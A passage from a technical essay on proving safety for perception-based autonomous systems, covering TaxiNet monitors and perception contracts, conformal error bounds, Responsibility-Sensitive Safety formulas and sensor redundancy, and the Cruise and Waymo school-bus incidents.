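Accuracy is a poor guide to safety here. TaxiNet has its lowest accuracy, 22%, when the aircraft is left of the line and pointing straight ahead, yet 99% of its outputs there are safe. Its accuracy is the same in both of the last two rows, but 3% of its outputs are unsafe on the left and 26% on the right. A team that can collect only a limited number of new training images should collect them on the right-hand side of the taxiway. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industry partner already uses these specifications to help write requirements for the network.

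The method also works with finer divisions of the taxiway. With 101 position bands, perception had 303 possible outputs, and the model of the controller and the aircraft had 92,709 states. The tool produced an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

An assumption can also serve as a run-time monitor, but the aircraft's true state is unavailable then, so the monitor cannot compare estimates with it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generate a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. For three bands it has seven states, one for each row of the table. It can track the aircraft because, in the model, the aircraft starts in a known place and always moves exactly as commanded, so the commands alone determine its position. A controller could use the same calculation to steer without a camera. On a real taxiway, wind and slipping tyres would make the position uncertain. The monitor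 would then have to allow for several positions at once and reject more estimates, and in the worst case it would accept no sequence of estimates.

Even in the idealised model, the monitor interrupts too often to be practical with this network. PRISM confirmed that the aircraft never breaks a limit with the monitor in place, but the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. At the published error rates, it is about 8% after two decisions. With a more accurate version of the network, this probability rose much more slowly.

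### Contracts learned from data

A generated assumption gives the most perception error the controller can tolerate, but a real network may do much better or much worse. *Perception contracts* start from what the network actually does. Miao and colleagues define a contract $M$ as a map from each true state $x$ to a set $M(x)$ of possible estimates, which must meet two conditions. Let $R$ be a set of safe states that the machine would never leave if its perception were perfect, and let $E'$ be the environments under study, such as a range of light and weather.

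$$\textbf{Conformance:}\quad h(x, e) \in M(x)\quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ e \in E'$$

$$\textbf{Correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R\quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ y \in M(x)$$

Conformance means that the network's estimates always fall within the contract. Correctness means that no estimate within the contract can cause the controller to take the machine out of $R$. If both hold, the machine stays in $R$ for as long as it operates, by the same step-by-step argument used for the set $C$ in aircraft collision avoidance.

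Engineers build a contract roughly as follows:

1. Record the network's estimates for many known states and conditions.
2. Fit a simple description of the errors to these data, such as a range of estimates whose limits change with the state.
3. Use program analysis to check correctness. The camera and the network no longer appear in this problem, so conventional tools can handle it.
4. If the check fails, narrow the contract or exclude some states and conditions.
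5. Test conformance by sampling new images.

Narrowing the contract makes correctness easier to prove but conformance harder to achieve. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents an algorithm that adjusts the contract using both the data and the safety requirement. Earlier contracts covered lane keeping on a straight road, a system with three state variables. The algorithm produced contracts for landing an aircraft on a runway and flying a drone through a series of gates, systems with 6 and 12 state variables. The contracts specify the positions and conditions in which each manoeuvre is safe. The analysis can also identify conditions that may make a manoeuvre unsafe, such as a low sun.

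For TaxiNet as published, the attempt would probably fail at the third step. A contract that covers all the recorded errors has to include the 211 images in which the aircraft pointed right but TaxiNet estimated that it pointed left. Some of these estimates would make the controller turn further right, so the contract would fail the correctness check. A contract that excluded those errors would pass the check, but the network would not conform to it. A developer would learn from this that the network or the controller has to change before anyone can prove the aircraft safe.

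Contracts are also all-or-nothing. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that when a network breaks its contract, the method cannot measure how unsafe the system is. Testing on sampled images cannot rule out rare breaches. If a network met its contract on all 11,108 test images, its true breach rate could still be as high as 0.027%, at 95% confidence. Over a journey of 1,000 images, that rate would give a 24% chance of at least one breach if errors were independent.

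### Error bounds that vary with the state

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning past errors into a bound on future ones, replaces "always" with a stated probability. It avoids the problem of rare breaches on long journeys by treating a whole journey as one sample. An engineer records $N$ complete runs with known true states, takes the largest perception error in each, and sorts these from smallest to largest. The bound is the value at position

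$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a new run of the same kind stays within it from start to finish. The reasoning is simple. If the new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

A single bound for the whole state space is often too loose, because it treats every place as equally difficult when perception is much worse in some than in others. TaxiNet puts the aircraft in the correct band for 84% of images from the centre but 25% from the far left.

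*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, from December 2025, therefore computes a separate bound for each region:

1. Divide the state space into rectangular regions $S_1, \dots, S_M$, and give each a share $\alpha_i$ of the permitted failure probability, so that the shares add up to $\alpha$. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and the shares that make the bounds tightest where the machine spends most time, and early in a run.
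2. For each recorded run, find the largest error that occurred inside each region.
3. Apply the conformal formula in each region to get its bound $\eta_i$. The probability that any of the bounds fails is at most the sum of the shares, $\alpha$.
4. Run a reachability analysis that allows any error up to $\eta_i$ while the machine is in region $S_i$. If the reachable states include no unsafe ones, the machine is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

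If the fourth step fails, the region where the reachable states spread out shows where perception has to improve.

The method's two case studies are simpler than taxiing or quite different from it. In the first, "mountain car", a network estimates a car's position from images. With 1,500 runs and a permitted failure probability of 5% shared equally among seven regions, each region's bound is the tenth-largest recorded error if every run passes through that region. The total width of the reachable sets was 21% smaller than with the best bounds that varied with time instead of state. With only two regions, the total width was much larger than with time-based bounds, so the regions have to be fine enough to separate good perception from bad. The seven-region analysis also took 256 hours, compared with 48.

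The second case was a small simulated racing car that used a laser scanner to take a corner. The guaranteed minimum distance from the wall improved only slightly, from 20 centimetres with the best time-based bounds to 21 with the best regional bounds.

The 5% in these studies is far above what aviation accepts, and the method cannot easily reach lower values because the formula yields a finite bound only if $N$ is at least about $1/\alpha$. A failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a whole journey would require about a billion recorded journeys. Leaving the bounds doesn't necessarily cause an accident, so the true accident risk may be much lower, but the method doesn't guarantee that it is.

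These bounds are also valid for only one controller. A different controller would take the machine through different states, so engineers would have to record new runs. A generated assumption also depends on the controller, but it stays valid when the network changes. For TaxiNet-style systems, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal bounds while the aircraft moves and tests them on a simulated taxiing task.

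### When the premises fail

All these methods need data to connect a real network with the analysis, and they rely to different degrees on three premises. The images have to represent what the camera will see, conditions must not change afterwards, and for some methods errors have to be independent from step to step. The consequences differ when a premise fails:

| Method | Images not representative | Conditions change | Errors persist |
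|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | Computed risk is wrong by an unknown amount | Computed risk describes the old conditions | Risk of several errors in a row can be far too low |
| Generated assumption | Still valid, but tests may wrongly suggest the network meets it | Still valid, but the network may stop meeting it | Still valid for any sequence of errors |
| Learned contract | May not cover the network's real errors | Proof lapses if errors leave the contract | No effect while errors stay within the contract |
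| Conformal bounds | Stated probability no longer holds | Stated probability no longer holds | Allowed within a run, but runs must be independent |

Even a perfectly representative set of images gives only estimates of the error rates. TaxiNet never reported "right" in 2,101 images taken while the aircraft was pointing left, so the model sets the probability of that error to zero. But the data are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.14%. A rate that high would raise the left-pointing risk in the example only from 0.006 to about 0.008, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prove a risk of one in a million.

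Păsăreanu and colleagues tried replacing the single probabilities with confidence intervals, but this made the computation so much harder that they could cover only four steps within two hours, and they left out errors that never occurred in the data. Peper and colleagues also use intervals, and their model checker assumes the least favourable probabilities within them. But intervals account only for having too few images, and can't correct for images from the wrong places or seasons. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) also notes that several earlier methods simply assume their model of perception is pessimistic enough.

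**No change in conditions.** Watson and colleagues tested this premise by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark, TaxiNet reported that it pointed left more often than it gave the correct answer. They then computed the worst-case chance of breaking a limit over 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

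| Light | Chance of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| All images pooled, light drawn at random at each step | 31% |

(These figures are not directly comparable with the 17% for ten decisions. Watson and colleagues count errors for each combination of position and heading, whereas the earlier model treats the two as independent.)

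The pooled figure is ten times the true risk on a bright day but little more than half of it in the dark. An operator who relied on it would have no reason to stop taxiing at dusk. Watson and colleagues recommend a separate error table for each condition and provide a rule that bounds the risk when the order of conditions is unknown. This approach covers only changes that someone has thought of and photographed, so it gives no protection against wet tarmac if all the images show a dry taxiway.

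The conformal study calls its blurred mountain-car images a realistic shift in conditions because the network was trained on images without blur. But the runs used to set the bounds had the same blur as the runs used to test them. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can compute valid bounds for a network working outside its training conditions, but not that existing bounds stay valid after a change nobody has measured.

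Peper and colleagues address this by computing how confident they can be that their model still fits a new environment. Their theorem applies to the state where the model fits worst, but they report the median confidence over all states because some states have too little data to give a useful number. The median can stay high even when the model no longer fits in nearly half the states, and those could include the dangerous ones. This makes the median more useful as a warning that conditions have changed than as a guarantee.

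**Independent errors.** In the TaxiNet model, the quickest way off the taxiway from a perfect start takes three wrong commands. The controller turns right when it should go straight, and then twice goes straight when it should turn left. The probabilities of these errors are 0.27, 0.20 and 0.17, and if they are independent, the probability of all three is

$$0.27 \times 0.20 \times 0.17 \approx 0.009.$$

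As with a detector's consecutive misses, the risk is higher if the errors share a lasting cause, such as a shadow that makes the aircraft seem to point further left than it does. In the extreme case, the third error would occur only in runs where the first two had already happened. The probability would then be 0.17, almost twenty times higher, even though the confusion matrix would be the same.

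Light is one such lasting cause, but it has little effect on the average risk here. The heading accuracies imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of journeys were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average risk over 40 steps would be about 33%, close to the pooled 31%. But the risk would be distributed differently, with nearly all the violations happening in the dark.

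Conformal bounds use the largest error in each run, so it doesn't matter whether errors cluster within a run. But the runs must still be independent of each other, and real recordings may not be. A thousand runs recorded over one week at one airport share the same weather, season and paint on the ground, so they may contain little more information about those conditions than a handful would.

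## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: writing a safety property for open roads

A taxiway has edges, so engineers can state exactly when an aircraft has left it. Safety is harder to specify on a public road, where a car can be in a collision however well it drives. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to reject "never collide" as a specification, since a car could satisfy it only by staying off the road.

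The three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They proposed that a self-driving car should instead never *cause* a collision, and they called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The law doesn't define "reasonable" in numbers, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote formulas for five rules:

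- Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way where necessary, even to someone who should have given way to you.
- Take care where you cannot see.
- Avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

A car can follow these rules and still hit someone. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. If she steps out farther away, the car must brake even though its light is green. Under this rule, Uber's car should have braked for Herzberg, who was in the road while the car still had room to stop.

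### The following distance

The rule about the vehicle ahead requires a minimum gap. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The gap has to be at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}} \,\right]_+$$

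where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time,
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time,
- $a_{\text{own}}$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply,
- $a_{\text{front}}$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car, and
- $[\;]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the response takes 1 second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops:

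$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ metres}$$

That is 2.8 seconds of driving, somewhat more than the two seconds in the common rule of thumb. The next table shows how much distance the car would have needed if one of its assumptions is wrong, and how fast it hits the front car in the worst case if it keeps only 56.5 metres.

| What is different | Distance needed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
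| Nothing | 56.5 m | No impact |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 14 mph |
| Front car is travelling at 18 m/s, not 20 | 61.3 m | 14 mph |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 25 mph |
| Response takes 2 seconds | 91.0 m | 37 mph |

An error in the perceived gap has the same kind of effect. If perception overestimates the gap by 10%, the car treats 51.4 metres as 56.5 and, in the worst case, hits the front car at 14 mph. An error of five metres matters this much because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If perception misses the front car completely, the software has no gap to compare with $d_{\min}$, so it cannot guarantee that the car follows the rule, as Volk and colleagues point out.

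Each extra tenth of a second of delay also adds about 3.3 metres to the safe distance in this example. This matters for designs that move part of the driving software off the vehicle. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) assesses such designs with an extended version of RSS.

### Why the rules prevent collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation *dangerous* when the gap is shorter than $d_{\min}$. They prove by induction that a car following the rule never runs into the one ahead, provided that the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{front}}$ and does not reverse:

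1. When the rear car sets off, the gap is safe, because the rules forbid a stopped car to start moving in a dangerous situation.
2. While the gap stays safe, there can be no collision. The gap would have to become dangerous before it reached zero.
3. At the moment the gap becomes dangerous, it still equals $d_{\min}$. The rear car now has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $a_{\text{own}}$ or harder. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, this is enough even if the front car brakes as hard as expected.
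4. Either the gap becomes safe again and the argument returns to step 2, or the rear car stops and the argument returns to step 1.

The model also sets a minimum lateral distance, using the same reasoning. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, since cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side. The car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each nearby car and obeys the strictest, which is possible because the limits never contradict each other. If the rules also told a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof.

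If all road users follow the rules, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this result to road users who cannot see each other by letting each car assume that hidden vehicles drive at reasonable speeds and follow the rules.

A single careful car among careless ones gets a weaker guarantee. Suppose the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind has no time to stop and no free lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for the crash. The car behind could prevent it only by always leaving enough room to stop for a stationary vehicle. That takes about 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with very hard braking of 10 m/s², and they note that drivers on busy motorways commonly leave much less.

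The whole proof assumes correct perception. Within the response time, the car has to know the position, speed and lane of every relevant road user, and who has priority. In terms of perception contracts, RSS proves correctness but not conformance. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) therefore describes a design that uses RSS to check only the planning software and adds another monitor for perception.

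### How far a car would have to drive

A company could try to skip the formulas and simply drive until its record speaks for itself. Suppose a car has serious crashes at a rate of $r$ per mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

To be 95% confident that the rate is below $r$, we need $n$ to be large enough that a car with rate $r$ would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

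$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours. At 30 mph, showing with 95% confidence that a car matches this rate takes 90 million miles without a fatal accident. They wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, and showing that would take 90 billion miles, or $3/r$, where $r$ is the target rate of fatal accidents per mile. Their own figure is 30 billion, or $1/r$, but a car exactly at the target rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. One fatal accident during the test would raise the requirement from $3/r$ to about $4.7/r$. They also argue that any change to the planning software would mean restarting the test, since the new version might have new faults.

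Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, report that German roads had 4 deaths but 509 injuries per billion kilometres in 2019, so a test based on injuries needs about a hundredth of the distance of one based on deaths. But it provides less evidence about the rare crashes that kill people.

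### Multiplying small probabilities

RSS is meant to make such mileage unnecessary for planning, because a proof covers every situation within its assumptions, but perception still needs statistical evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow one safety-critical perception error per billion hours and propose to achieve this with three sensing systems that use different technologies. Each system decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority decision.

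The vote goes wrong only if at least two systems fail together. Let $p$ be the probability that one system misses a danger in a given hour, and also the probability that it reports a false one. Let $c$ be how many times likelier two systems are to fail together than if they were independent. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of error, so

$$P(\text{wrong vote}) \le 6\,c\,p^2.$$

With $p = 10^{-5}$ and $c = 1$, the bound is $6 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which meets the target. Developers could then test each system separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings instead of testing the car for a billion hours.

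Mobileye still multiplies miss probabilities in this way, but with two channels instead of three. One uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the validation needed at tens of thousands of hours. That seems too low for the 2017 target even if the channels are perfectly independent. By the $3/r$ rule, 30,000 hours without a failure shows only that a channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours. For two such channels, that gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate.

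Independence matters far more than this. For two systems whose failures have correlation $\kappa$ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), Gottschalk and colleagues derive

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \kappa p + p^2.$$

When $p$ is tiny, $p^2$ is much smaller still, so the first term dominates unless $\kappa$ is tiny too. With $p = 10^{-5}$:

| Correlation $\kappa$ | Probability that both fail in an hour | $c$ |
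|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-10}$ | 1 |
| 0.00001 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 2 |
| 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ | About 1,000 |
| 0.25 | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | About 25,000 |
| 0.6 | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | About 60,000 |

The three-system plan meets its target only if $c$ is below 1.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about seven in a million. A correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would consider negligible, makes joint failures a thousand times more common.

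The last two correlations in the table are close to ones that Gottschalk and colleagues measured. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and found a correlation of 0.71 between their errors. Giving the networks different designs barely changed this, and giving them separate training data lowered it only to about 0.58. Five networks that each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle had an average error correlation of 0.25. Special training could make errors less correlated, but large reductions also made the networks less accurate.

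These are toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues do not claim that the figures apply to cameras and radar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a physical reason to expect better from real sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can mistake harmless metal objects for dangers, while a camera is less prone to that mistake but works less well in bad weather. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, so the two would not make the same error.

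The physical argument is good for some conditions and weak for others. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light overexposes cameras and saturates lidar at the same time, making safety violations significantly more frequent. Mobileye's second channel also has radar, which should help here. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy can also fail when software delays or corrupts data before the system combines it, or when sensors are misaligned even though each one appears healthy. Fully separate channels protect against some of these faults, but not against faults in equipment they share.

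Developers also can't easily measure whether the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that measuring it takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, because the evidence would have to come from joint failures, the same rare events that developers had hoped not to wait for. In their most favourable scenario, a direct test of perception needs 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost over a trillion euros to label. Two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million images, but with a correlation of 0.01 the number is 37 billion, so the saving depends almost entirely on the assumption that the systems are nearly independent. Separate channels are still worth having, since even correlated ones fail together less often than one fails alone, but they don't justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

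### Ice, slopes and the choice of parameters

The formula for $d_{\min}$ also needs numbers that no sensor measures directly. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined it in a project that Intel, then Mobileye's owner, supported. Braking depends on friction, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. For a slope at angle $\theta$ and a friction coefficient $\mu$, the most a car can slow down is

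$$a = g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

On a slippery road with $\mu = 0.4$, this is 3.9 m/s² on the level but only 2.9 m/s² on a 10% slope, about the difference between the first and fourth rows of the earlier table. Turning also uses some of the tyres' grip, and overheated brakes or worn tyres can reduce braking further. The front car may have better brakes than expected, or it may brake on a cleared strip of road while the car behind is on ice half a metre to the side.

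Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the brakes in the earlier example are swapped, so that the rear car slows at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres. But the rear car is still faster at the end of its response time, and by the time the speeds match it has gained 7.5 metres on the front car. The cars would therefore collide, even though their calculated stopping points don't overlap. The original proof had assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes. The corrected version checks the distance between the cars throughout the manoeuvre.

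One set of cautious values for all conditions would make the car unusable. For two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances ranging from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "possible ice on a hill". Engineers would prove the car safe within each region's limits, and the car would switch between regions as conditions change.

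They admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty around. I think it does move the uncertainty, but to a more useful place, because the open question is now whether the car has chosen the right region. However, recognising ice or fog may itself require a learned component.

Someone also has to decide how much caution is reasonable. If a car assumed the one ahead could brake without limit, it would have to treat every vehicle as stationary and, in the first example, keep 81.5 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) presents them as a balance between safety and usefulness that may differ between cultures. Mobileye's later safety architecture gives the provider a larger role. According to the trade article *New safety architecture for autonomous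 driving*, the provider must disclose which risks it considers reasonable and which unreasonable, and the system must fail no more often than human drivers do.

RSS's caution also limits its use in testing. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, looks for crashes that the car could have avoided. Many situations that violate the RSS distance are still easy to survive, so ScenePilot uses shorter distances based on the limits of physics.

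### IEEE 2846

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider in a set of driving scenarios, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. The standard doesn't require RSS, and it doesn't set numerical values for the assumptions. A companion document from 2025, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and validating those values. IEEE states that following this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

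An amendment, 2846a, covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. IEEE (2026) reported its publication in May and listed eight voting companies in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. So the industry now has a common list of assumptions, but it still lacks the officially chosen values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for.

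### Rules that conflict

RSS avoids contradictions among its own rules, but a car also has to obey traffic law and take its passengers to their destination, and these two requirements can conflict. If a parked van blocks the lane, the car can either cross the centre line, which is normally illegal, or wait behind the van indefinitely.

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed *rulebooks* for such cases. Each rule gives every trajectory a score for how badly it breaks that rule, and the designers rank the rules. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, $y$ breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than $x$ does. If staying on one's own side ranks above making progress, the car waits as long as the van is there. With the opposite ranking, it drives around the van, provided that avoiding collisions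 ranks above both.

Designers may leave some rules unranked, so one trajectory can be neither better nor worse than another. This is an advantage if society has no settled view on which rule matters more, but the car still needs some way to choose. A rulebook also makes the priorities visible, so a regulator could object to them before a crash. However, the car still has to score trajectories using its own estimate of the world.

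### A person beneath the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

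The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after such a collision. One of its cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track her.

Under RSS, the robotaxi would probably not be to blame for the first impact, because the woman landed in front of it with almost no warning. The dragging is harder to fit into the model. RSS forbids a stopped car from moving off when it is too close to a road user, and one could read this as covering someone underneath the car. But its distances are defined for road users ahead, behind and to the side, and its purpose is to prevent collisions. It has no formula that covers making an injury worse after a collision.

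A suitable property would require the car to stay where it is after any impact that might involve a person, until someone has confirmed that nobody is under it. This conflicts with the rule about clearing the road, which is also a safety rule because a stationary car can cause another crash. A rulebook could rank staying in place above clearing the road. In this case, the ranking would have made no difference if the software had applied the higher rule only to people it was tracking, because it estimated that nobody was there.

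Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. As with Uber's tracking history, Cruise could fix this without first improving the network that had failed to recognise the person.

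## Waymo and stopped school buses: a clear rule that was still broken

For school buses, the law has already written the safety property. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is standing with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the driver's side) extended, according to CBS News. Drivers then have to wait until the signals end. With $\mathbf{U}$ for "until", the rule is roughly

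$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{bus signals on} \Rightarrow (\text{car does not pass})\ \mathbf{U}\ (\text{bus signals off})]$$

Unlike the safe following distance, the formula has no parameters to choose. Even so, Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed school buses more than 20 times in Austin, Texas, during the 2025–26 school year. Waymo says none of these incidents involved a collision.

### A fix, a recall and more violations

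The first case to attract national attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street next to a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet drives about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before.

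Most of the later evidence comes from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, counts 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

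| Date | Violations in Austin so far | What Waymo had done |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | 14 | Told the district that software updates were in place |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Finished updating all its cars three days earlier |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | Announced a recall |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Filed the recall a month earlier |
| 25 March 2026 | At least 25 | |

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the January total, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes the March incident.

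Some of the five violations between 5 and 20 November may have involved cars that did not have the update yet, but that can't explain the later violations. On 1 December, a car passed a bus that had been flashing red for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

### Moving off to get out of the way

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some cars stopped correctly for school buses and then drove on. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to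 clear the road.

In these cases the car was already yielding to the bus, so detection was probably not the problem. The planning software applied a sensible rule in the wrong situation because a different module had changed. Engineers could have tested the new prediction method on its own, and found it more accurate on average, without discovering this interaction. A rule about clearing the road took priority over a rule about staying still, as it did when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath.

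The fix changed the ranking so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for a bus with active signals. Waymo chose this fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November, along with other improvements to behaviour around school buses. The recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December formally recorded the defect but did not change how the cars drove, because they all already had the update.

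Waymo linked this defect to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. The recall report covers only cars that were stopped or stopping, but the district also described cars that passed a bus without stopping.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. A test of that size is useful for recording how the lights look on each bus, but it can't show that a rare failure has been fixed. If a car wrongly passed one bus in 1,000, it would have about a 90% chance of completing 100 test encounters without a mistake.

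### The wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on the morning of 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car but does not steer it.

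The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and another followed the car.

The car had obeyed the law until the assistant answered. The recall's fix might not have helped, because it applies to a bus with active signals and the assistant had just told the car that there were none. The NTSB did not explain the mistake in its preliminary account or describe how the car's own software had classified the lights.

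A wrong "no" is much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing, while a wrong "yes" only makes it wait needlessly. As at Uber, making a person responsible for a hazard was not enough to control it. A safer design might require more than one person's answer before the car moves, or might keep it still while its own sensors detect a stop arm.

NHTSA's investigation includes this human support. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025) defines Waymo's driving system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". The first question is about the role of remote assistance and the criteria for deciding when a car may pass a stopped school bus. A proof about the onboard software would therefore cover only part of the system that NHTSA is examining.

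### The position in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If it includes the 14 Austin violations up to 5 November 2025, at least 15 incidents happened after the fix. The Austin district's published totals account for at most 11 of these, so NHTSA probably knows of incidents that have not become public.

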